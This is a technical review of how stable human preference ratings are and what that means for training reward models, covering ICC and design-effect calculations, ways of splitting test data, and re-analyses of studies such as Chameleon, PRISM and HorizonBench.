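If the total is 1.00 and the two covariances are 0.27 and 0.60, the trait accounts for 0.27, the state for 0.33 and error for 0.40.

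Either kind of repeat alone leaves two parts mixed. A study with one rating per context would find the 0.27 but could not divide the remaining 0.73 into state and error. A study with many ratings in a single context would find the 0.60, but someone who is strict only at work would look strict everywhere. (Showing a person the identical answer again is another kind of repeat, which measures how consistent their judgment is.)

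The method also counts as state only what the context tags capture, so a participant's unrecorded bad mood ends up in the error. Collecting several reports close together helps. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a 14-day study of an AI companion, fits one level for each participant and another for each of that participant's days. It can therefore distinguish someone who usually rates sessions low from someone having a bad day, and both from a single bad session.

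### How much people vary in daily life

The best-known measurements come from experience sampling of personality. In studies published in 2001, the psychologist William Fleeson asked students to rate their own behaviour five times a day for two to three weeks, for instance how extraverted they were being at that moment on a scale from 1 to 7. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) reports that a typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to another than people's averages varied from each other, and as much as their emotions did. Yet people's average ratings for one week typically correlated with their averages for another at about .9.

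Both findings follow from the same equation. Averaging m ratings from one person leaves the trait intact but divides the variance of everything else by m, as long as the occasions are independent. The trait's share of the variance in these averages, their reliability, is therefore:

reliability = (m × ICC) / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

With five ratings a day for a week and an ICC of .20, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of the 35 ratings a reliability of 7 / 7.8, or about .90. The week's average therefore mostly reflects the person, even though a single rating mostly reflects the moment.

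An ICC of .20 is typical of later work on personality in daily life. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites values from .18 to .33, and *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality*, which followed more than 900 people for six days, found .16 to .26. But the ICC depends on whom researchers ask and what they ask about. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, the ICC ranged from .31 to .55 for behaviours and from .54 to .67 for inner experiences.

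Researchers also disagree about how much of a person's variation is real. Some people may simply use a wider range of any rating scale. Earlier studies found that people whose ratings varied more on one subject also tended to vary more on others, even subjects as different as their own moods and characters from *The Simpsons*, and took this as a sign of the habit. *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality* considers another explanation plausible.

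None of these people were rating AI. The closest direct evidence is in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), where participants repeatedly rated messages written by a language model. For most questions, including how effective and professional a message seemed and what emotions it caused, the ICC was between .54 and .82. Most of the variation was therefore between people, the reverse of the usual pattern for personality. Empathy ratings were the exception, at .23. Participants gave these on a finer scale, from 0 to 100, so it is unclear whether empathy depends more on the individual message.

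Even these values may not apply to the comparisons that most reward models learn from. Someone who gives every message a high score adds to the variance between people, but that habit doesn't affect their choice between two answers because it raises both scores equally. Their choices still reflect their taste for one kind of answer over another, and the ICC of that taste could be much lower or higher.

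### The Chameleon dataset

In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) looked for trait and state in what people write online. Their dataset, Chameleon, released in January 2026, contains 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 users, with three posts per user, each from a different subreddit (topic community).

Two tools analysed each post. SEANCE counted words associated with emotions, thinking and social life, and LangExtract used the language model GPT-4o to find psychological patterns in the text. GPT-4o then answered standard questionnaires in place of the post's author, as if it were that person, once from each tool's output. This gave every post two sets of scores on 26 dimensions of personality, values, motivation and attitude to risk.

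The average ICC was .26 with SEANCE and .28 with LangExtract. Harry and colleagues concluded that 72 to 74% of the variance was state. But each user had only one post per subreddit, so they had to estimate state and error together. They gave three arguments that the 72 to 74% was not mostly noise.

The ICCs hardly differed across the 26 dimensions, with a standard deviation of .02, and the two tools gave similar values. Harry and colleagues argue that noise would have produced more scattered results, but with 1,667 users, random numbers would also give nearly the same ICC each time.

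Random data need not give an ICC near zero. The average of three random numbers has a third of the variance of a single number. If each number has a variance of 1, treating the variance of the averages as variance between people gives an ICC of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or .25, even though the data contain no stable differences between people. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that sampling error in the three-post averages inflates their estimate. If they calculated the ICC this way, their result of .26 is barely higher than random numbers would give.

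A later paper by two of the same researchers, *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026), supports this reading. Harry and Feng removed the bias and recalculated the ICC for the five personality traits. The average was .013, with values from −.007 to .022. (An estimate can fall slightly below zero when the true value is near it.) For these traits, about 1% of the variance is between people, rather than 26 to 28%.

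Harry and colleagues called their original estimate conservative because correcting it would leave an even larger share of the variation within people. But that share includes error, so scores that measured almost nothing would also have a trait share near zero.

Their remaining argument, which is better, is that posts differed between communities in ways psychologists would expect. Posts in a suicide support community scored higher on neuroticism and lower on feeling competent, posts in a depression community scored higher on neuroticism, and posts in a personal finance community scored higher on security and achievement. Both tools found all five differences, which would be unlikely if they were noise. But these three communities supplied only 221 of the 5,001 posts, and the result does not show how much of the total variance comes from the writer's state of mind. The topic may also matter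 more than state of mind, since almost anyone asking about savings will mention goals and safety.

Scores for the same trait from the two tools correlated at only .06 on average. If both tools measured the same trait and state equally well, with independent errors, this correlation would equal the share of variance due to trait and state combined. The trait accounts for 1% of the variance, so on that assumption state accounts for roughly 5%. The rest could include something real that only one of the tools detects, but nothing in the dataset shows that it does.

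Harry and colleagues attribute the low correlation to differences in calibration. If they mean that one tool gives higher or more spread-out scores, that can't explain it, because such differences don't affect correlations. They also point out that the tools' profiles of all 26 scores for a post correlated at .71. But people's profiles tend to have a common shape. For example, a distressed user and an ambitious user in the paper both score much higher on benevolence (4.5 and 5.07) than on gambling (1.5 and 2.38). Judging by the paper's formula, the comparison did not remove this common shape, so even two different people's profiles might correlate well.

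Chameleon provides little evidence about how ratings of AI answers would vary, because it measures text that people wrote between 2006 and 2016 rather than judgments made for a reward model.

### What Chameleon's reward-model test found

Harry and colleagues also used the dataset to test whether reward models' scores change with a user's state. They grouped the posts into six profiles, such as "distressed-vulnerable" and "driven-assertive". GPT-4o wrote one answer to each of 127 questions about opinions and personal dilemmas. Three reward models scored each answer seven times, once with no information about the user and once with each profile added to the prompt.

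| Reward model | Change for the distressed profile | Range over all six profiles |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | +0.76 | +0.31 to +0.77 |
| DeBERTa | −1.08 | −1.16 to −0.89 |
| Skywork | −1.12 | −1.12 to −1.02 |

The changes are in standard deviations. Harry and colleagues conclude that training a language model with ArmoRM would teach it to prioritise vulnerable users, while training it with Skywork would teach it the opposite.

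The experiment does not establish this. Each reward model's scores moved in the same direction for all six profiles, and Skywork's changed by nearly the same amount for each, so the presence of a long description may mostly explain the change. Training also depends on how scores differ between answers to the same prompt. Harry and colleagues scored only one answer per question, so they could not see whether a profile changed those differences.

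They also argue that a good reward model should give an answer the same score whoever the user is. This rule suits qualities such as factual accuracy, but a reward model that takes context as input is designed to break it, so that a hurried user can get a shorter answer.

In a companion test, three language models gave similar replies whichever profile they received, and Harry and colleagues call such models "state-blind". But the models were told to answer as the person in the profile, so the test measured how well they played a role. A model could fail it and still adapt well to an anxious user.

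### Many people once, or fewer people often

A developer with money for 2,000 ratings could ask 2,000 people once or 100 people 20 times. The better choice depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC) and on what the developer wants to estimate.

Suppose N people each give m ratings, on a scale where the total variance is 1. One person's average then has a variance of ICC + (1 − ICC)/m. Averaging over N people divides this by N:

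Var(population average) = (ICC + (1 − ICC)/m) / N = (1 + (m − 1) × ICC) / (N × m)

With N × m ratings that all came from different people, the variance would be just 1 / (N × m). Repetition therefore multiplies it by:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Survey statisticians divide the number of repeated ratings by the design effect to get the equivalent number of independent ratings. With an ICC of .27 and 20 ratings per person, the design effect is 1 + 19 × .27, or 6.13. For estimating what people want on average, 2,000 ratings from 100 people are therefore equivalent to 2,000 / 6.13, or about 326 independent ratings. But the reliability of each person's average rises from .27 with one rating to 5.4 / 6.13, or about .88, with 20.

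The .27 is Chameleon's uncorrected figure for both tools combined, so it is only an illustration here, though it does fall within the usual range for personality in daily life. The result changes a great deal with other values:

| ICC | Design effect | Independent ratings that 2,000 are worth | Reliability of a person's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| .013 (Chameleon, corrected) | 1.25 | 1,604 | .21 |
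| .27 (illustration) | 6.13 | 326 | .88 |
| .55 (AI-written messages, low end) | 11.45 | 175 | .96 |
| .82 (AI-written messages, high end) | 16.58 | 121 | .99 |

When people hardly differ, the developer's choice of whom to ask has little effect on the estimate of the population average, but 20 ratings per person are far too few to show what is distinctive about anyone. Twenty ratings describe each person very well when people differ a lot, but most of those ratings add nothing to the estimate of the average.

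Ratings from N people can never be worth more than N / ICC independent ratings, however often each person answers. For 100 people and an ICC of .27, the limit is 370. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), 24 students talked with the same AI agent in ten daily sessions and answered ten questions after each, which produced 2,270 ratings in all. If the ICC for a question was .55, the students' answers to it could never be worth more than about 44 independent ratings, however many sessions they had.

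So far this favours asking each person once, but finding and instructing a new person costs money too. Suppose that costs $20, each rating costs another $0.50, and the budget is $3,000. With an ICC of .27, asking people once pays for 146 people and 146 independent ratings. Asking 100 people 20 times costs the same and is worth 326. Asking 120 people ten times is slightly better, at 350. In general, the best number of ratings per person is the square root of:

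(cost per person / cost per rating) × (1 − ICC) / ICC

In this example it comes to about ten. Some repetition can therefore pay off even for a developer who cares only about the average.

All these calculations assume that each rating comes from a separate, unrelated occasion. If the 20 ratings instead come from four contexts, five in each, a person's state in a context affects all five ratings there. With the earlier shares of .27 for trait, .33 for state and .40 for error, the reliability of the person's overall average is about .72 instead of .88. To estimate an overall average, a developer should therefore spread the rating requests over as many situations as possible. To learn what someone wants in one context, it is better to ask several times there, since five ratings would measure that preference with a reliability of about .88.

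### Shared and personal reward models

Most developers train a single reward model for everyone, and for this the calculation favours asking many people for a few ratings each. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical bound on how far a reward model's error on its training data can differ from its error across the whole population. In the bound, more ratings per person reduce only the uncertainty due to variation within people, while more people also reduce the uncertainty due to variation between them. With a fixed number of people, some uncertainty therefore remains however many ratings each one gives. For a fixed total number of ratings, the bound is lowest when every rating comes from a different person, though it does not account for recruitment costs.

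Averaging over many people does not correct a problem they all share, though. If 2,000 annotators all judge answers at a desk, with no deadline and no need for the answers, that situation affects every rating. For a shared reward model, the developer should recruit many people and ask each a few times, in the kinds of situation where they use the assistant.

A personal reward model needs more ratings from each person. In an example from Barreto and colleagues, 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, so a shared model can satisfy at most 51% of them, while a personal one could in principle satisfy everybody. With an ICC of .27, the reliability of a person's average rating is .65 with 5 ratings, .79 with 10, .88 with 20 and .94 with 40, so the benefit of asking again shrinks quickly.

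Developers can reduce the number of comparisons they need from each new person by learning from other people first. In Barreto and colleagues' method, the reward for an answer is a weighted sum of features. The model learns the features from everyone's comparisons, without anyone naming them. A new person's comparisons are then used only to set that person's weights. Something like brevity might get a high weight for one person and a negative weight for another. The system adapted well to new users after 30 comparisons each. With ten, it predicted their choices correctly about 70% of the time.

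These users were simulated, however. Each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, and always chose accordingly. Real people's preferences vary from moment to moment and they make errors, so they would probably need to give more than 30 comparisons.

With an ICC of .27, even a perfect estimate of someone's average explains only 27% of the variance in individual ratings. A personal reward model needs information about the situation to predict whatever part of the remaining variance is predictable.

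### Splitting the test data

To check a reward model, developers test whether it predicts ratings they set aside before training, often at random. When each person gives repeated ratings, this puts the same people in both the training and test data, so a model can score well by identifying a person and predicting their usual answer.

Ganesan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences*, measured how misleading this can be. They used 17,051 video diary transcripts from 238 people in a health programme connected with the World Trade Center, who recorded entries for up to 90 days. On the same days, participants rated their symptoms of post-traumatic stress, giving a score from 1 to 5. Using data from 20 of these people, the researchers trained a model to predict the day's score from the transcript and tested it in three ways.

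| Test data | Model's average error | Error when always guessing the training average |
|---|---|---|
| Random days | .520 | .660 |
| People not in the training data | .757 | .619 |
| Later days from the same people | .455 | .598 |

The model looked useful when tested on randomly chosen days, but for new people it did worse than ignoring the diaries. The random-day test did not reveal this failure. There were only 20 people in total, so the result for new people depended on a handful of individuals. Other models in the study, trained on 190 people, did better than guessing the average for new people.

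The study predicted symptoms from diaries, not preferences between AI answers, but feedback data have the same structure. Ganesan and colleagues point out that about 20 workers supplied 80% of the annotations in Anthropic's HH dataset. A random split of those data mostly tests a reward model on people whose annotations it was trained on, and nobody outside Anthropic can split the public version by person instead.

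How to split the data therefore depends on how the developer will use the model. If it will serve people who gave no ratings, the developer should keep all the ratings from some participants out of training. If it will predict what known users want next week, the developer should train on ratings up to a certain date and test only on later ones. Otherwise the model may be tested on Tuesday's ratings after learning from Thursday's.

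A model can score well on a split by time and still be poor at predicting changes within each person. When Ganesan and colleagues tested a model on later days from 190 people already in its training data, its predictions correlated with the true scores at .655. The correlation between people's average predicted and average true scores was .962, but the correlation within one person over time was only .297. The model was much better at identifying who had severe symptoms than at detecting when a person's symptoms became more severe. A developer who collects context tags to learn how preferences change with the situation should therefore report the within-person result separately, since the pooled result can be high even when the within-person result is low.

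Testing a personal reward model for new users requires both splits. The developer keeps some people out of the main training, adapts the model to each of them with their early ratings, and tests it on their later ones. Barreto and colleagues tested their method on 500 simulated users kept out of training, but those users' tastes never changed, so it remains unclear how long a model adapted to a real person would stay accurate.

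## Rating the same answer again: stable, absent and changed preferences

A reward model adapted to one person stays accurate only if that person would later judge the same answer in much the same way. Researchers test this by showing people items they have already judged. A person's test-retest agreement is the share of these items on which they repeat their judgment. Exact matches are rare on a 100-point scale, so researchers usually count ratings within some distance, such as 15 points, as a match. Low agreement can have several causes, and a developer should respond differently to each.

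### Five reasons for a different rating

Suppose someone rates an answer 80 out of 100 and later rates the same answer 40. They may have no opinion, which survey researchers call a non-attitude, and have put the slider somewhere arbitrary both times. They may have formed an opinion on the spot each time from whatever came to mind, so a neutral reply to a political question seemed balanced at first and evasive later. One of the ratings may be a slip or a misreading. Their situation may have changed, for instance because they are now in a hurry. Or they may really have changed their mind.

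Two ratings can't separate these explanations, but a longer series might. The series below are invented and leave out small random errors.

| Reason | Five ratings of the same answer | What else would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 80, 40, 65, 15, 90 | Offering a "no opinion" button |
| Opinion built on the spot | 80, 40, 80, 80, 40, following the wording of the question | Varying the wording, the order and the neighbouring answers |
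| Slip or misreading | 80, 40, 80, 80, 80 | Reading times, and a chance to correct the rating |
| Different situation | 80, 40, 40, 80, 40, lower whenever the person is in a hurry | Context tags |
| Change of mind | 80, 40, 40, 40, 40 | Asking what happened in between |

An opinion formed on the spot and a response to the situation can look alike, because the situation affects what comes to mind. For training, it matters whether the assistant should respond to what changed the rating. An assistant should probably notice that a user is in a hurry, but it should not learn from which answer was on the left. In the trait-state-error sum, the effect of hurry is part of the state, while slips and non-attitudes are part of the error.

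### A greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that people's answers to some political questions had little to do with their answers to the same questions months earlier. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI training data contain many such answers. Its main evidence comes from the chats in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), where participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the resulting score out of 100.

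Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated. In 136 pairs (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. They then kept only the pairs with exactly the same prompt, answer and model, which left 44, with an average gap of 35 points. They sorted these by hand.

| Classification | Cases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 |
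| Opinion built on the spot | 14 | 33.1 |
| Slip or confusion about the task | 4 | 31.0 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | 22.0 |

In one of the slips, the model only repeated the user's message, and the person rated this 47 once and 1 the other time. A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54, which the researchers counted as an opinion built on the spot. In their most striking example of a non-attitude, one person gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello", which greeted the user and offered help.

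The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the 44 cases, but that percentage does not apply to ratings in general because those cases were all chosen for having scores that disagreed. They are 3.7% of the 683 pairs, which is not a proper rate either, because some of those pairs were not exact repeats and the paper does not give the number of exact repeats with similar scores. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are.

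The 136 larger gaps are also weaker evidence than they seem. In 70 of those pairs, the prompts matched but the answers were not identical, so the person may have been responding to a real difference.

A further claim, that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to more than half of their similar pairs, is hard to reconcile with the figure of 136 out of 683. It seems to come from a larger set of pairs in the paper's robustness checks, where scores differed by at least 15 points in 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. Each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations opens with up to four rival answers to the same prompt, which gives at most six pairs per conversation, or 48,066 in total. The larger set therefore probably consists mostly of pairs of rival answers, which people were supposed to score differently.

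### How far apart the PRISM repeats were

Most of the repeats in the 44 cases must have come within an hour or so of each other, because PRISM's whole task, including a survey and six conversations, took 70 minutes on average. That left little time for a new situation to arise or for a lasting change of mind. Ghafouri and colleagues nevertheless treat the cases as a test of stability over time.

Some of the repeat ratings may have been made at the same time. After the opening turn, participants saw two replies from the same model to each message and rated both. Short replies can easily be identical, so a person could see the same text twice on one screen. Several of the published examples look like this. One message begins "I disagree", and another asks whether the model wants to change the topic. Both messages continue a conversation, and it is unlikely that someone typed either one again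 in a different conversation and received exactly the same reply.

In opening turns, the same answer could appear beside different rivals. Someone who uses the slider to rank the answers on the screen might put a plain greeting at the top when the others are worse and near the bottom when they are warmer. This might explain the greeting's scores of 10, 50 and 100, which Ghafouri and colleagues say no plausible preference could produce. A reward model that learns from comparisons uses only the order within each set, so these scores might not be a problem for it. PRISM records the rival answers, so researchers could check whether they explain the scores, but Ghafouri and colleagues report no such check.

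Scores of exactly 50 are also suspicious. They appear in four of the paper's nine examples of identical PRISM items with different scores, which would be unlikely by chance on a slider without visible numbers. If the slider started in the middle, some people may have left it there, and their 50 would be closer to a missing answer than to an opinion.

Some of these ratings may still reflect non-attitudes. People probably don't care much about a reply to "Hello", and indifference would make them more likely to leave a slider alone. However, the researchers decided which cases were non-attitudes partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They put all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in that category, along with seven of the eight factual questions, but none of the cases involving taste, values or a task. The classification therefore mostly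 reflects what the messages were about. Only four of the 44 cases concerned values, although these are the judgments Ghafouri and colleagues worry about most. PRISM contains few exact repeats of long answers to difficult questions, because such answers rarely come out word for word the same.

### Harm ratings

For the *PluriHarms* dataset (2026), people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. They saw no AI answers, and nobody rated the same prompt twice. Removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

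Ghafouri and colleagues therefore had to define inconsistency differently. They sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated for each person:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within a theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings

A low value means that the person gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme, which is good only if the prompts merit similar ratings. Suppose four prompts about privacy range from an innocent question about a chief executive's degree to a request for a child's personal details. One rater gives all four a 90, and another gives them 5, 20, 80 and 95. The first rater will tend to look more consistent under the formula, even though the second has arguably read the prompts more carefully.

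Raters with below-median inconsistency scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the others, so counting only this harsher half's votes will change some labels from harmless to harmful. Those changes show that the two groups disagree, but they don't show that the more lenient group had no real opinions.

The flips came from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half of the raters changed the labels of 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. There was no comparison with a random half of the raters. With only five votes per prompt, some borderline labels would change whichever half the researchers removed.

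Ghafouri and colleagues did a more informative analysis of the same data, comparing pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In two of the pairs, similar numbers of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the change in the average rating differed greatly between the two.

| Request | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points | Average for each wording |
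|---|---|---|
| Override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |
| Look for security flaws in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |

For the app, increases and decreases cancelled out, as they would with random error. For the reactor, the wording that mentioned ignoring alarms seemed more dangerous to people overall than the one that mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown. A larger sample would remove the problem with the app, but would only give a more precise measurement of the difference for the reactor. This kind of test can therefore help separate opinions that depend on wording from noise, at least when the two versions mean the same thing.

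### Whether averaging is enough

Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection that inconsistent ratings average out. If people choose at random between two greetings, the best-fitting reward difference will be close to zero, which is correct when nobody prefers either one. They reply that some inconsistency is biased in one direction. For example, if people without an opinion tend to pick the longer answer, training on more data will make the reward model favour length. This reply is sound in principle, but their main evidence for such a bias is the difference between harsh and lenient harm raters, which does not come from repeated items.

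The researchers accept that better statistical models of noise exist, such as ones that give each annotator their own error rate, but argue that non-attitudes and wording effects need different treatment. They say a developer should discard or downweight ratings that reflect a non-attitude, and improve the question when there is a wording effect. That seems right, but a developer can't tell the two apart from a single rating of each item.

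Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that people weren't paying attention, because inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and varied with wording and content. Even so, someone who passes every check can occasionally misplace a slider. Age, politics, income and other traits did not predict which of 97 harm raters were inconsistent, so a developer could not use those traits to screen them out in advance.

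The paper also concedes that nobody knows how common these problems are or whether filtering by consistency makes reward models better. To find out, developers would have to pay for deliberate repeat ratings. In the paper's example, five annotators rate 2,000 items each at $0.50 per rating, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The repeats come at least 20 items after the originals, so that annotators are less likely to remember their scores.

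The suggested minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per annotator is too low for judging individuals. If someone's true agreement rate is 70%, 20 repeats will typically give an estimate between 50% and 90%, and choosing by coin toss would give 50% on average. With 100 repeats per annotator, as in the example, the range narrows to 61–79%.

### Ten people after three days

One recent study deliberately repeated comparisons of AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers, but only one drew on notes about the person. Three days later, ten of the participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

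| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Because of this result, the researchers tested their reward model only on "much better" judgments. Stronger preferences are plausibly more stable, but with so few comparisons, a gap this large could easily be due to chance (p is about .17, even if all 75 comparisons were independent). A language model selected pairs in which the notes made a substantial difference, so agreement on ordinary pairs may well be lower. However, a move to "about the same" counted as a change, so some of the 24 changed judgments may not have been reversals.

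If they were all reversals, two very different explanations would fit the 73.9%. In one, people have a preference about every pair but sometimes choose the wrong answer. Two choices agree when both are right or both are wrong, so with an error rate e:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.739

This gives an error rate of about 15%. In the other explanation, people have firm preferences about some pairs and toss a mental coin for the rest. If f is the share of firm preferences:

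f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.739

Here f is about 0.48, which would make more than half of the "much better" judgments non-attitudes.

Asking a third time would not distinguish between the two explanations, because all three choices would agree 61% of the time under either one. Asking a fourth time would, because the choices should split two and two for about 10% of pairs if people merely make errors, and for about 20% if they choose at random when they have no preference.

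The difference affects how good the reward model looks. The model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences correctly. If people simply make errors, a perfect model could reach about 85%, so this one has plenty of room to improve. If they choose at random for half the pairs, no model could do better than about 74%, and this one is already close to the limit.

### Shorter and longer gaps

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found much steadier judgments. Eight annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI answers from 1 to 5. Each saw three pairs again at least 12 items later, with the left and right answers swapped. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. No rating changed by more than one point.

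The repeats came in the same round of work, so people may have remembered some of them, and judging similarity is a different task from saying which answer is better. Even so, the results show why it isn't enough to check that each annotator is self-consistent. Each annotator was fairly consistent, but different annotators agreed rather poorly about similarity of meaning (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They may have had stable but different ideas of what counts as the same meaning. Similarly, one person might take "helpful" to mean informative and another might take it to mean kind, and both would pass a test of consistency.

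Even an expert's judgments can change a good deal over several months. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the role of each segment, then repeated the whole task twice, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. The expert had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. In two of the myths, the same role often began one segment earlier or later than before, which suggests that the expert was hesitating between neighbouring interpretations rather than choosing at random. The study covers only one person reading ancient literature, but it suggests that a changed label isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness.

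### Everyday preferences over 13 weeks

To recognise a change of mind, researchers must follow people long enough to see whether the new preference lasts. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings. In each survey, participants used a seven-point scale to rate 52 everyday preferences about topics such as food, crowds, daily rhythms and work style. They also named something new they intended to do in the coming fortnight, picked six preferences it might affect, and rated those too. At the next survey, they said whether they had done it and rated the six again.

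Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this definition, 17.5% of 470 events changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). This percentage depends heavily on the choice of a three-point threshold.

| Smallest move that counts | Events that changed preferences | Average number of ratings that moved in those events |
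|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 |

A one-point difference on a seven-point scale is well within ordinary inconsistency, so the 69.6% is weak evidence about the effect of events. Three points is the distance from neutral to either end of the scale, so it seems a reasonable threshold for a large change. But someone who chose two points could report that events change preferences nearly half the time, and someone who chose four could report that they hardly ever do.

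A more serious problem is that the estimate has no comparison with periods in which nothing happened. Suppose events had no effect, and each rating independently had a 12.9% chance of moving by three points or more in any two weeks. Two to five of the six ratings would then move in 17.5% of cases, the same figure Li and colleagues found. Those cases would involve 2.2 moved ratings on average, compared with the observed 2.61, so the real moves cluster somewhat. Events could cause this clustering, but so could a few inattentive respondents.

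Participants re-rated the six preferences even when a planned event fell through or was delayed, so these cases, which Li and colleagues left out of the estimate, could serve as a comparison. If 17% of cancelled events also came with large changes, there would be little reason to attribute the changes to the events that took place. If only 5% did, events might account for roughly 12 percentage points. The comparison would be imperfect, because a cancelled trip can affect people too. Researchers could also compare the six linked preferences with the 52 general ones over the same two weeks, though participants had picked the six because they expected them to change and may have rated them accordingly.

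The estimate also uses only two ratings of each preference, which isn't enough to distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one. Participants continued to rate the preferences linked to earlier events in later surveys. If a rating rose from 2 to 6 and stayed there, that would be good evidence of a change of mind, but if it soon returned to 2, that would suggest a slip or a temporary situation.

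These results concern everyday preferences rather than AI answers, and the participants were unusual. All of them completed all seven surveys, so the results exclude people who dropped out, perhaps because their lives had become more eventful. About 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, and nearly all were under 40. People who rate things for a living may use scales more consistently than others, or may have learned to fill them in quickly.

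For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years. Each participant compared several models without knowing which was which. One model had learned from that person's own 2023 ratings, and another from everybody's ratings. The personal model was only marginally better. This may be because people's preferences had changed, because a handful of short conversations is little to learn from, or because people's tastes do not differ much. Participants judged new answers rather than the ones they had rated in 2023, so the comparison does not show which explanation is correct.

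### Inferring a change or asking about it

Li and colleagues used their human data to build a test of whether language models detect changes in a user's preferences. The test contains 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. In one example, a restaurant owner likes comforting stories when she is upset. After a fire at the restaurant and several other events, she prefers step-by-step plans. The conversations about these events do not mention the new preference. The model must choose the reply that suits her best from five options, one of which fits her old preference.

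The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. The test included only questions that five other test runs got wrong without the conversations, which removed the easy ones. When a model was wrong about a changed preference, it picked the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if its errors had been spread evenly. Average accuracy was 25.1% for changed preferences and 27.9% for unchanged ones. Models therefore lean slightly towards outdated preferences, but most of their errors have other causes.

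The researchers also tested two newer models on 200 of the questions. With only the relevant conversations to read, GPT-6 Astra answered 27% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised accuracy by 22 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon.

A real assistant could get such a sentence by asking, which would also be safer than guessing from events. Under Li and colleagues' three-point definition, 82.5% of the events in their human data did not change people's preferences, so an assistant that assumed a change after every event would usually be wrong.

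## Context tags and how a reward model can use them

A context tag records a person's temporary situation, such as a deadline or a bad mood, alongside their rating. Such situations may come and go several times a week, whereas a user can tell an assistant about a lasting change of mind once. A tag is useful for training only if it helps predict which answer the person prefers and the assistant can also obtain it when it later replies to someone.

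### A reader who is sometimes in a hurry

Suppose someone often chooses between a short and a detailed answer. When hurried, they choose the short one 80% of the time, and when not hurried, 30%. They are in a hurry on half of all occasions. Data without tags mix the two situations, so the pooled probability is an average, weighted by how often each situation occurs:

P(short) = P(hurried) × P(short if hurried) + P(not hurried) × P(short if not hurried)

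= 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

A model trained on these data always gives the short answer, because the person prefers it 55% of the time. A model that also receives the tag gives the short answer when the person is hurried and the detailed one when they are not, so the person gets the answer they prefer 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 75% of the time.

The gain of 20 percentage points depends on the preference reversing. If the person chose the short answer 80% of the time when hurried and 60% when not, the short answer would be the better choice in both situations. The tag would then improve the predictions without changing what the assistant does.

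*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model "hidden context". One example is an annotator whose preferences depend on the day of the week. The paper shows that a reward model trained without this information combines the different situations in a way that few people would choose deliberately.

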